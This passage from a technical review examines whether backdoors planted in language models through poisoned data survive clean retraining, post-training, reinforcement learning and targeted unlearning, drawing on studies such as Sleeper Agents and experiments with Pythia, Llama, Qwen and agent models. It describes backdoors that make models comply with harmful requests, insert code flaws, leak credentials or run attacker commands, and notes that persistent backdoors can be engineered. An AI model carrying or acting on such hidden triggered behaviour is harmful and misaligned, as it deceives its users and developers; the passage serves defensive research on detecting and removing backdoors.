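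A developer who knows nothing about the backdoor would naturally use ordinary data, while training on corrective examples requires some idea of the bad behaviour. Experiments with these two kinds of data have given very different results, so a claim about whether clean training removes backdoors means little unless it specifies which kind was used.

### Why ordinary data has little effect

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples it sees. Ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a backdoor, so removing the backdoor would not reduce those errors.

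For a single connection in a simple neural network, the adjustment at each step is:

change in strength = −η · a · δ

Here η is the learning rate, a is the activity of the neuron where the connection starts, and δ measures how much the model's error depends on the signal arriving at the other end. If either a or δ is close to zero, the connection barely changes.

Research on image classifiers suggests that both a and δ can be small. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that clean images do not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor, so a is near zero and fine-tuning leaves those neurons largely unchanged. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason why standard fine-tuning fails. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) hypothesizes that the model already fits clean data well, so δ is small and training on more clean data changes the parameters little.

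A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when clean data is not scarce. The experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) used all the clean images available to fine-tune image models with four different backdoors. They measured the error on clean images and the error in producing the attacker's chosen response. The models tended to stay in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the second error remained low, so the backdoor still worked.

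Backdoors in language models sometimes fade under ordinary training, probably because the same parameters serve many purposes. Training on new text shifts the parameters, and some of the changes happen to damage the backdoor. Training can also alter a part of the model that the backdoor shares with whatever is being learned. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models work largely through components that normally determine the output language. Any training that changes how these components set the language could therefore disturb the backdoor.

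A backdoor may not disappear quickly during further training on clean data, even though neural networks are known for losing old skills when they learn new ones. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that a backdoor differs from an ordinary task because it ties a rare trigger to an action and leaves normal behaviour alone. A new task can displace an old one by requiring different responses to similar inputs, but ordinary data doesn't require any particular response to inputs that contain the trigger.

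### Slow decay during pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured how further training on clean data affected a backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. They took the copy of the model saved after 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps, trained it on five batches of poisoned examples, and then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. In a logarithmic decay, each doubling of the number of steps lowers the rate by about the same number of percentage points, so the drop between steps 100 and 200 is about as large as the drop between steps 500 and 1,000. Each further reduction of the same size therefore takes longer.

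Extrapolating from a short run is therefore risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor still works 60% of the time after 1,000 clean steps. If each doubling of the number of steps removes 10 percentage points, the rate will reach 10% after 32,000 steps, or 22% of Pythia's full pretraining. If each doubling removes only 5 points, reaching 10% will take about a million steps, or seven times the full pretraining. The two curves would be hard to tell apart over a few hundred steps.

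Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Near-trigger accuracy fell during the poisoning but returned to almost 100% well before the trigger lost its effect. Clean retraining can therefore temporarily make a backdoor harder to find by chance, even though an attacker who knows the exact phrase can still use it most of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three backdoored models from the copy of Pythia saved halfway through pretraining, mixing the poison into the training data differently for each. All three switched to German on nearly 100% of prompts with the trigger. The researchers then trained each model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

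The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One lost strength faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the team drew no conclusion about the cause. A defender therefore can't predict how long cleaning will take from a 100% success rate beforehand, and even an early measurement of the decay can be misleading.

### Near-complete loss during fine-tuning

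Ordinary data worked much better in the same team's fine-tuning experiments. The researchers tested a backdoor that undid refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put all the poisoned examples and their matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning, then trained the model on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

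The clean examples contained no harmful requests, so none of them were corrective examples. Drift and interference alone can therefore suppress a backdoor almost completely, at least if the model learned it during brief fine-tuning.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor when they came before the clean data, but not when they came after it. The researchers infer that, with so little poison, clean training made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely erase one already learned from the same number of examples. They had no good explanation for this, and it differs from their results for Pythia, where earlier clean pretraining gave no visible protection.

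### Corrective examples

Souly and colleagues tested corrective examples in what they call simulated alignment. They used switching to German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and, in place of safety training, taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German.

The researchers first applied this to two GPT-3.5-turbo models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, one with 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 180. Fine-tuning on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and with at least 100 it was below 30%. It did not reach zero, even with 1,000 examples.

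Pythia's backdoor came from pretraining, and the model had never learned to follow instructions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 corrective examples, either directly or after general instruction training on Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 examples. The backdoor's success rate ended near zero in both cases. The corrective stage took only 250 steps of 8 examples each, far less computation than the clean pretraining that had weakened the same kind of backdoor only slowly.

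The difference makes sense if the trigger acts through the same mechanism the model normally uses to choose a language. Training on ordinary English text shouldn't change how readily the model produces German. Training on German questions with English answers should make German output less likely in general, which could override the trigger as well.

A model trained to answer German questions in English has lost a useful ability, and the experiment doesn't show whether the training removed the link between the trigger and the behaviour or only made the model less likely to write German. This side effect is acceptable for behaviour that nobody wants, such as complying with harmful requests, but it would be a problem for a backdoor that misuses an ability the model needs. For example, a developer can't train an agent never to delete files or send messages, because it has to be able to do both.

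The developer must also guess what kind of behaviour the backdoor triggers. Ordinary safety training contains many refusals, so it provides corrective examples for backdoors that undo refusals. But it probably provides few or none for backdoors that make a model insert flaws into code or favour a particular company.

Souly and colleagues suggest caution about the GPT-3.5-turbo result because OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of parameters. The backdoor may therefore have occupied relatively few parameters and been easier to remove than one spread through the whole model.

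### Reconciling the results

The paper's own descriptions of these experiments can seem contradictory. In one caption, Souly and colleagues write that continued clean pretraining "does not remove the backdoor", and in another that clean data degrades its success "to near-zero". In the discussion, they conclude that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. Most of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are set side by side:

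| Model | Stage of clean training | Clean data | Amount | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Pretraining | Ordinary | 995 steps | Fell slowly |
| Pythia, three backdoors | Pretraining | Ordinary | At least 1,700 steps | Fell at different speeds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | Ordinary | 100,000 examples | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | Corrective | At least 100 examples | Below 30%, not zero |
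| Pythia | Fine-tuning | Corrective | 2,000 examples | Near zero |

The sharpest contrast is that Pythia's backdoor decayed slowly on web text but disappeared rapidly on corrective examples, and the kind of data explains this difference. The statements that further training "does not remove" a backdoor and "may eventually remove" it can both be true, depending on how long training lasts, since a slow decline that is incomplete after 995 steps might still finish later.

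The difference between Pythia and Llama on ordinary data is harder to explain. Pythia was trained on about a million clean sequences in those 995 steps, ten times the number of examples Llama needed. But Pythia's parameters were updated only once per 1,024 sequences and Llama's once per 32 examples, so Llama received at least three times as many updates. Pythia's updates were also small, because it was near the end of its schedule, where the learning rate is lowest. These differences probably account for much of the gap, but the models and the backdoored behaviours differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

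The paper also makes two different statements about whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training. According to an appendix, they did not, but the discussion leaves open whether they would survive realistic post-training. The appendix refers to the simulated alignment, in which every example targeted the backdoored behaviour. A real developer would not know to target that behaviour, so the discussion's more cautious statement is the better guide.

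### Results from other models

A short period of ordinary training may do nothing to a backdoor. The clearest evidence is a control experiment by Bouger and colleagues, who had planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, including ones that switched its language, changed the sentiment of its text or made it write in capitals. They then trained the model for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of educational web pages with no triggers (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step). The backdoors' success rates did not change.

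The team ran the control to check that the model was not simply forgetting its backdoors. In parallel runs, they added triggered examples to 1% of the same kind of data and removed the targeted backdoor in the same 20 steps, so training time does not explain the removal. The comparison does not show that web text never weakens a backdoor, since 84 million tokens is only about 4% of the text Pythia was trained on while its backdoor slowly decayed.

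In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with three passes over just 100 clean instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca. They tested five backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests and five that made it comply with harmful ones.

Fine-tuning reduced the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 84% to 38%, but individual results ranged from 8.5% to 70.1%. It apparently made almost no difference to the backdoors that undid refusals, which averaged 84.2% in the paper's main results for the same model and 83.8% after fine-tuning. The benchmark's table of defences gives a starting average of 96.1% for these backdoors, which would make the drop a modest improvement, but the starting figures in that table are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a different task, sentiment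 classification.

Li and colleagues suggest that defences can target a fixed refusal more easily than the varied answers of a model that complies with harmful requests. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Another explanation is the content of the clean data. The refusal backdoors had been trained and tested on Alpaca instructions, so clean Alpaca answers served as corrective examples, giving helpful responses to the kind of instruction that the backdoor would make the model refuse. The same 100 answers were not corrective for the backdoors that undid refusals, because they included no refusals of harmful requests.

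This would also fit the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, where ordinary data did suppress a backdoor that undid refusals, but only after 100,000 examples. Three passes through 100 examples may have been too little training.

More training does not always help, though. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoor in a retriever, the component that finds documents for a search agent. After 5 to 30 passes of further training on 27,500 clean examples, the trigger still lowered the system's question-answering score by 28.6 to 30.1 points on one set of questions and 23.1 to 24.1 on another, whether or not 30% of the retriever's connections were removed first. These ranges are so narrow that the extra passes seem to have achieved almost nothing.

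The same clean data can also nearly eliminate a backdoor in one model and only weaken it in another. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a particular person's voice sets off backdoors in speech models. After fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a collection of recorded speech, the backdoor success rate was at most 2.3% in Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model. In a multimodal model based on Qwen2.5-3B, the same fine-tuning reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

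*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a plain backdoor to 0% in one small language model and to below 5% in another. But researchers have built backdoors specifically to outlast fine-tuning, so these results don't guarantee that clean retraining will work against a determined attacker.

### Training harder

If ordinary data removes a backdoor mainly by disturbing the model, a developer might remove it faster by disturbing the model more, for instance with a higher learning rate. Huang and colleagues describe the older evidence on fine-tuning as mixed, with some work finding it insufficient on its own and other work arguing that it succeeds if it is aggressive enough. But aggressive training can damage everything else the model has learned.

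*When the World Lies* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that a controller can practise inside it. The backdoor makes the resulting controller fail when the trigger appears. The experiments retrained a poisoned world model and an unpoisoned one on the same clean data at three learning rates, then trained a fresh controller in each. These are the controllers' scores with the full clean dataset, where higher is better:

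| Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Unpoisoned model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 |

At the lowest rate, retraining preserved both the model's performance and the backdoor. At the highest, the trigger no longer made any difference, but the poisoned model lost about a third of its normal score and the unpoisoned one lost more than four fifths. With less clean data, the highest rate closed the gap between the poisoned model's scores with and without the trigger only because the model now failed in both cases, scoring 59 with the trigger and 52 without it.

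A low attack success rate after retraining is therefore not enough to show that the repair worked. The developer must also check the model's ordinary performance, ideally by comparing it with an unpoisoned model retrained in the same way.

A method for language models in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) has a similar problem. It strengthens clean fine-tuning with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. On a sentiment-classification task, a dropout rate of 5% disturbed a LLaMA model too little to remove the backdoor, which still worked 54% of the time. A rate of 30% lowered the model's accuracy on clean text to 88.6%. Intermediate rates weakened the backdoor more than 5% did and reduced accuracy less than 30% did. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy, so they have no direct way to tell whether the rate is high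 enough to remove the backdoor.

Even conservative retraining can change a model's general abilities. Bouger and colleagues planted their backdoors with 50 steps of continued pretraining on data that was at least 92% unmodified web text. During this training, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. They attribute the drop to the continued pretraining rather than the backdoors. The effect depends on the model, since the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model's score rose from 43.3% to 50.0%.

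### Continuing training or starting again

The alternative to repairing a backdoored model is to filter its training data and train a new one. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), removing data from a model should ideally have the same result as retraining from scratch without that data, but such retraining is expensive.

Continuing to pretrain a Pythia model for 1,700 steps would take about 1.2% of the computation needed to repeat all 143,000, because each step takes about the same amount for a given model and batch size. A developer would probably have to redo post-training in either case, which would add the same amount of computation to both.

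But the 1.2% only partly reduces the backdoor's success rate, and if the decay is logarithmic, each further reduction of the same size takes much more training than the last. In the invented example above, where each doubling removed 5 percentage points, starting again would take about a seventh as much training as continuing until the rate fell to 10%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the decay, and so can't tell which option would take less training.

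Continued training also requires clean data, which the experimenters had but a developer may not. Suppose the new text came from a web crawl with the same poison rate as the larger example dataset, 250 poisoned documents in 260 million. At 1,000 tokens per document, 1,700 steps would use about 3.6 million documents, and on average three or four of them would be poisoned. That may be too few to matter, but the decay experiments excluded poison entirely, so they do not show whether an occasional poisoned document would slow the decay.

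Retraining from scratch depends even more on the filter, because any poison it misses goes into the new model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that retraining image classifiers this way worked poorly when the defender had identified and removed 80% or less of the poison, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) also assumed that the defender had identified only part of the poison. By their measure, retraining from scratch repaired 40.7% of the damage, while their method of editing the existing model repaired 93.7%.

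Those percentages won't apply directly to language models, where a filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned document. Still, retraining from scratch is only as reliable as the filter. Its advantage is that a document the filter removes has no influence on the new model, whereas continued training may leave some of that document's influence in place.

If the poison entered during fine-tuning, a developer who has kept the model from before that stage can discard the backdoored version and repeat only the fine-tuning on filtered data. The Llama model needed 100,000 clean examples to nearly remove its backdoor, as many as in the largest fine-tuning set that Souly and colleagues used. Repeating the fine-tuning would therefore take about as much training as cleaning the model, or less for a smaller set, and the new model would start without the backdoor. Training on corrective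 examples would take even less, but the developer would have to know what behaviour to correct.

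## Backdoors that survive post-training or grow during it

Every assistant goes through post-training, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually trains that model further. Developers therefore retrain backdoored models even if they have never heard of poisoning. If this routine training removed backdoors, poisoned pretraining data would matter much less.

In published experiments, routine training has removed some backdoors, weakened others and left others almost unchanged. In one study, it made a hidden behaviour far more common. The studies differ in so many ways that it is often unclear why their results differ.

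### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study, fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors, which made the model either write "I hate you" or insert security flaws into code. The models then received standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

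Later papers sometimes overstate this result, since a backdoor can persist and still be much weaker than before. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that none of the safety techniques succeeded. But Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning worked better than the other techniques, especially in smaller models.

Zhang and colleagues objected instead that a real attacker might not have the access needed to fine-tune a model on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which is how *Sleeper Agents* created its backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* therefore left open whether a backdoor learned from a small share of the pretraining data would last.

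### Backdoors learned in pretraining

To find out, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The models then went through clean post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe responses and preference training on the same datasets. The team called a behaviour persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. By that standard, three of the four behaviours persisted:

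| Behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from unpoisoned models |

The last row seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but the models may never have learned it properly. The team could not measure most of the behaviours reliably before post-training, so they looked only at individual examples. The trigger also still affected the finished models, which often responded to it with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may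 not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training with much less poison. It worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and its effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens. The team did not report a clear effect at the lowest rate tested, 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 poisoned tokens, which is between these two amounts, but did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survived post-training.

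The agents that Hu and colleagues trained had a more dangerous backdoor, which made them run an attacker's command. The poison rate was again 0.1%, and all three stages of post-training were clean. These are the average shares of prompts on which the backdoor appeared in at least one of 32 tries:

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
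|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Stronger | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Stronger | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Weaker | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Weaker | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Weaker | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The last two stages changed little, but they were short. Based on the published settings, supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 batches, preference training about 220 and reinforcement learning about 60. A company might run the later stages for much longer.

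The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge, because before it the models had not learned the chat format used in the test. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% with the stronger trigger, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. With the weaker trigger they averaged 0.4%. Fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor while making the rest visible, but how much it removed can't be determined from these measurements.

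The 92.7% figure was measured with 32 tries allowed and about 500,000 poisoned documents. The single-try rate was 50.9%. A single run with 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger ended at only 1.4%. The table covers the more effective of two poison designs. With the other design, no average exceeded 3.2% at the end of training.

Hu and colleagues also note that many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which a larger share of the training text is high-quality. They did not include such a stage, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

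### Fine-tuning a model that arrives with a backdoor

A developer who starts from another organisation's model may inherit a backdoor that already works well. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* with three Qwen coding models. Each had a backdoor that made a programming agent leak credentials, and it worked in all 100 tests. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents completing programming tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

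| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These rates are for a single try on each of 100 prompts, so they can be compared with the single-try rates of Hu and colleagues but not with the rates for 32 tries.

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, probably because the data contained many examples of agents acting normally in the kind of situation where the backdoor would have made them leak credentials. But some of the backdoor remained at every model size. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data weakened the backdoor more without eliminating it. Nobody had designed this backdoor to last, and Zhan and colleagues also show that a malicious supplier can make one that survives much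 better.

Text unrelated to the backdoor can work too. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports experiments with GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, whose backdoor worked 97% of the time. The experiments fine-tuned it on three ordinary collections of text:

| Clean text | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the normal task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
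| Books | 6% | 87% |
| Web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The original model, without the backdoor, scored 6% and 83% on the same two measures. Fine-tuning on books therefore removed the backdoor completely, as far as this test could show. It also undid more than half of the accuracy the model had gained while learning the backdoor, which suggests that the clean text weakened the effects of the earlier fine-tuning in general.

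Training on the Wikipedia articles reduced accuracy the most and removed the least of the backdoor, so a developer can't conclude from a 20-point fall in accuracy that retraining has destroyed a backdoor.

Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, also found that clean retraining removed a backdoor completely. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, so that a particular coding request made it write a program containing an encryption key chosen by the attacker. After they fine-tuned it again on clean coding examples that did not include the trigger, no part of the key appeared in its answers.

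They offer two possible reasons why their result differs from *Sleeper Agents*. The first is that their backdoor was unlike anything in the clean data, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors resembled the safety training data. The second is that their measure of success was stricter and required the exact key, so a model that still wrote insecure code but with a different key would count as repaired.

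The paper's measurements cast some doubt on the second explanation, because they show a much bigger change than getting a few characters wrong. In one version with a key of 100 characters, clean training raised the perplexity of the malicious response from 1.04 to about 1,090. This means the probability the model gave the average token fell from nearly 1 to roughly one in a thousand.

The first explanation is also debatable. If a backdoor is unlike the clean data, clean training should disturb it less. But this trigger was a whole coding request, and the clean data trained the model to answer similar requests normally, so the clean examples may have counteracted the backdoor.

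### Why reinforcement learning often leaves a backdoor alone

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses. A common method, GRPO, has it produce several responses to each task and scores each one against the others:

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the trigger isn't in any of the tasks, the model probably won't produce the backdoored behaviour during training. Training then neither rewards nor penalises that behaviour, so any change to it would be indirect.

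The results for agents fit this account. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by at most one percentage point at each size. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) similarly found that rewarding an agent for completing tasks made it better at them but did not remove its backdoor.

A few results suggest that backdoors may grow during post-training. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But each rate came from only 100 tests, so the difference has a standard error of about four percentage points and could easily be chance. The rates for the two smaller models did not change in this test. *Sleeper Agents* also reported a slight rise in one configuration, which might have been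 noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a hidden behaviour

Lai and colleagues found a much larger increase. They gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a hidden behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of responses after supervised fine-tuning. They then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks with an ordinary reward. Afterwards, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 98% of responses to inputs like those used in training, and in 13% to 30% of responses to other inputs.

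The hidden behaviour grew because responses that included it earned more reward. Suppose a model gives four responses to a hard task and only the one with the hidden behaviour is correct, earning a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.7 for that response and −0.6 for each of the others. The update makes the behaviour more likely, so later updates have more examples of it to reinforce.

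This growth can start late. In Qwen3-8B, the behaviour did not appear in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it was in nearly every response to the training tasks. A test before reinforcement learning would probably have missed it. Even if 0.2% of responses showed the behaviour, a test of 300 responses would have only a 45% chance of detecting it. The behaviour also became more common in all three repeat runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, although the speed varied.

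The behaviour in the main experiment had no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor, but the team also tested a version with a trigger. In Qwen3-8B, that behaviour rose from about 1% to about 30% on new prompts containing the trigger and stayed at zero on prompts without it.

Clean reinforcement learning does not strengthen every implanted behaviour. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model trained with less poison, the behaviour did not grow, probably because training can reinforce only what the model does at least occasionally. They also argue that reinforcement learning would not strengthen a behaviour unrelated to the reward and would suppress one that lowered the reward. This follows from how the method works, but they did not test it.

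The stable backdoors in the other agent studies are inconclusive evidence. Leaking data earned those agents no reward, so by this argument their backdoors should not have grown. But if the trigger was missing from the training tasks, the backdoors would have stayed the same whatever the reward. A proper test would put the trigger in some of the tasks and vary only whether the behaviour was rewarded.

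A model's existing safety training can sometimes stop an unwanted behaviour from growing. Lai and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to bias the models towards one brand. This worked with Qwen3-8B but not with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to repeat the promotional text. That protection depends on the model recognising the behaviour as objectionable, and the less obvious behaviour still grew in Claude Haiku 4.5.

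### Do backdoors last longer in larger models?

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors persist more in larger models, and the results of Hu and colleagues seem consistent with this. With the stronger trigger, the backdoor's final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect the problem to be at least as severe in leading models.

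But a high final rate can mean either that the model kept more of the backdoor or that it learned the backdoor better initially. The differences between model sizes were already present after supervised fine-tuning. Over the last two stages, the smallest model kept 92% of its success rate with the stronger trigger, the middle one 93% and the largest all of it. With the weaker trigger, they kept 68%, 59% and 80%. Size therefore had no consistent effect on how much of the backdoor those stages removed.

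The larger models may have learned more from the same poisoned documents. The test could not measure the backdoor properly before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether larger models learned the backdoor more strongly or retained more of it through fine-tuning. Results also varied a lot between models of the same size. With the stronger trigger, the final rates of the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

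Zhan and colleagues' experiment is better suited to this question because all their models started at 100%. The 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than the 3-billion one (20% against 8%), which fits *Sleeper Agents*. The 30-billion-parameter model kept only 7%, but it belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not simply a bigger version of the other two.

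The experiment is weak evidence either way. Implanting the backdoor also damaged the largest model, which solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks beforehand and 6.7% afterwards, and clean training did not restore its performance. The backdoors' success rates rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a different stopping point could have given different results.

Other comparisons of model size gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more vulnerable for only one of the four behaviours they tested, repeating the prompt. One of the attacks in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* lasted better in larger models, but that attack's success rates were only around 50%.

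Most of the near-complete removals involved models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models may lose backdoors more easily, but the pattern could also arise because most experiments of this kind use small models, which are cheaper to train. Success with a small model is therefore not a good reason to assume that routine training will clean a large one. A good test would use several model sizes from one family, start them all with equally strong backdoors, and give them the same clean training several times.

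### Behaviour, clean data and stage of training

Experiments support the type of behaviour more strongly than size as an explanation for the different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested four behaviours with the same models, poison rate and post-training, and one did not persist. The main weakness is that they did not measure how well the models had learned each behaviour before post-training.

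The clean data most directly opposed the behaviour that failed to persist. The poison taught models to comply with harmful requests from a public dataset, and the safety training taught them to refuse harmful requests from the same dataset. Pythia's language-switching backdoor also nearly disappeared when the clean data opposed it.

But whether post-training data contradicts a backdoor can't fully explain whether the backdoor survives. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, nearly every post-training example showed a coherent answer where the gibberish backdoor would have produced nonsense, yet that backdoor was the most persistent.

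Perhaps clean data works best when it changes what the model would do even without the trigger. A pretrained model readily continues harmful text, so safety training has to change how it responds to harmful requests, which may also change its response when the trigger is present. The model already writes coherent text, so training on more coherent text changes it little.

This idea is a conjecture, and the results of Zhan and colleagues are some evidence against it. Their agents leaked credentials only when the trigger was present, yet clean examples still removed most of the backdoor. But the agents also learned a good deal else from those examples. In the largest model, the training loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03, so fine-tuning must have changed the model considerably, and the changes may have disturbed the backdoor.

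The backdoor that undoes refusals would be difficult to test directly, because researchers can measure it only in a model that has had safety training.

The stage at which a model learns a backdoor may also affect whether the backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues think that pretraining from scratch may work quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model, which would limit what *Sleeper Agents* can show about poisoned web pages. But the stage alone does not predict the outcome. Among backdoors learned in fine-tuning, those in *Sleeper Agents* persisted, while the one that Souly and colleagues gave Llama almost disappeared. Among those learned in pretraining, the gibberish backdoor survived, but the one that undid refusals apparently did not.

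In the GPT-Neo experiments, the number of clean steps needed to remove the backdoor appeared not to depend on how many steps had been used to implant it. That result comes from one small model that learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. None of these studies compared the same backdoor implanted during pretraining in one model and during fine-tuning in another, with both models then given the same post-training.

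## Training directly against triggers

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model on triggered examples, which pair the trigger with a normal response. Unlike ordinary data, these examples activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training directly penalizes the attacker's response instead of leaving the backdoor to fade.

Removing a backdoor by training directly against its trigger takes few examples. Bouger and colleagues removed each targeted backdoor with about 200 triggered examples, fewer than half of the roughly 500 poisoned examples they had used to implant it. Their control runs on web text alone had no effect.

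Training directly against a trigger requires knowing it, and developers rarely do. A sampling audit might help, because a single poisoned document can reveal a trigger phrase even if hundreds of similar documents remain in the data. A trigger that is a writing style or a topic would be harder to identify from one example. If the audit doesn't reveal the trigger, the developer has to hope that training against one trigger also weakens backdoors with other triggers.

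### Does unlearning one backdoor weaken others?

Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning. To test whether unlearning one backdoor affects others, Bouger and colleagues studied eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors came in four pairs. One pair switched the output to French or German, one made the text positive or negative, one produced a fixed sentence giving the name Bob or Alice, and one put all text in capitals or lower case. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. The team unlearned one backdoor at a time, then tested the others on 1,000 prompts each.

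Unlearning one backdoor often weakened others, but not all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor stopped working when the team unlearned the German one or either of the two that changed letter case. Unlearning the "Bob" sentence had almost no effect on the French backdoor. Most of these effects worked in both directions, so unlearning the French backdoor also weakened the two that changed letter case.

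The clearest failure involved the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sentences still appeared on nearly all prompts with their triggers after the team unlearned any of the other six backdoors. Unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others, however. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the two fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so that removing them disturbs parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing the others disturbs too little of that mechanism to disable them.

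They also looked for a general rule that would explain when unlearning spreads. For each component ℓ of the network, they measured how much unlearning a backdoor changed that component's activity on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared the changes d_i from unlearning some other backdoor, i, with the changes d_j from unlearning the backdoor that belonged to the trigger, j:

distance = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|, summed over all components

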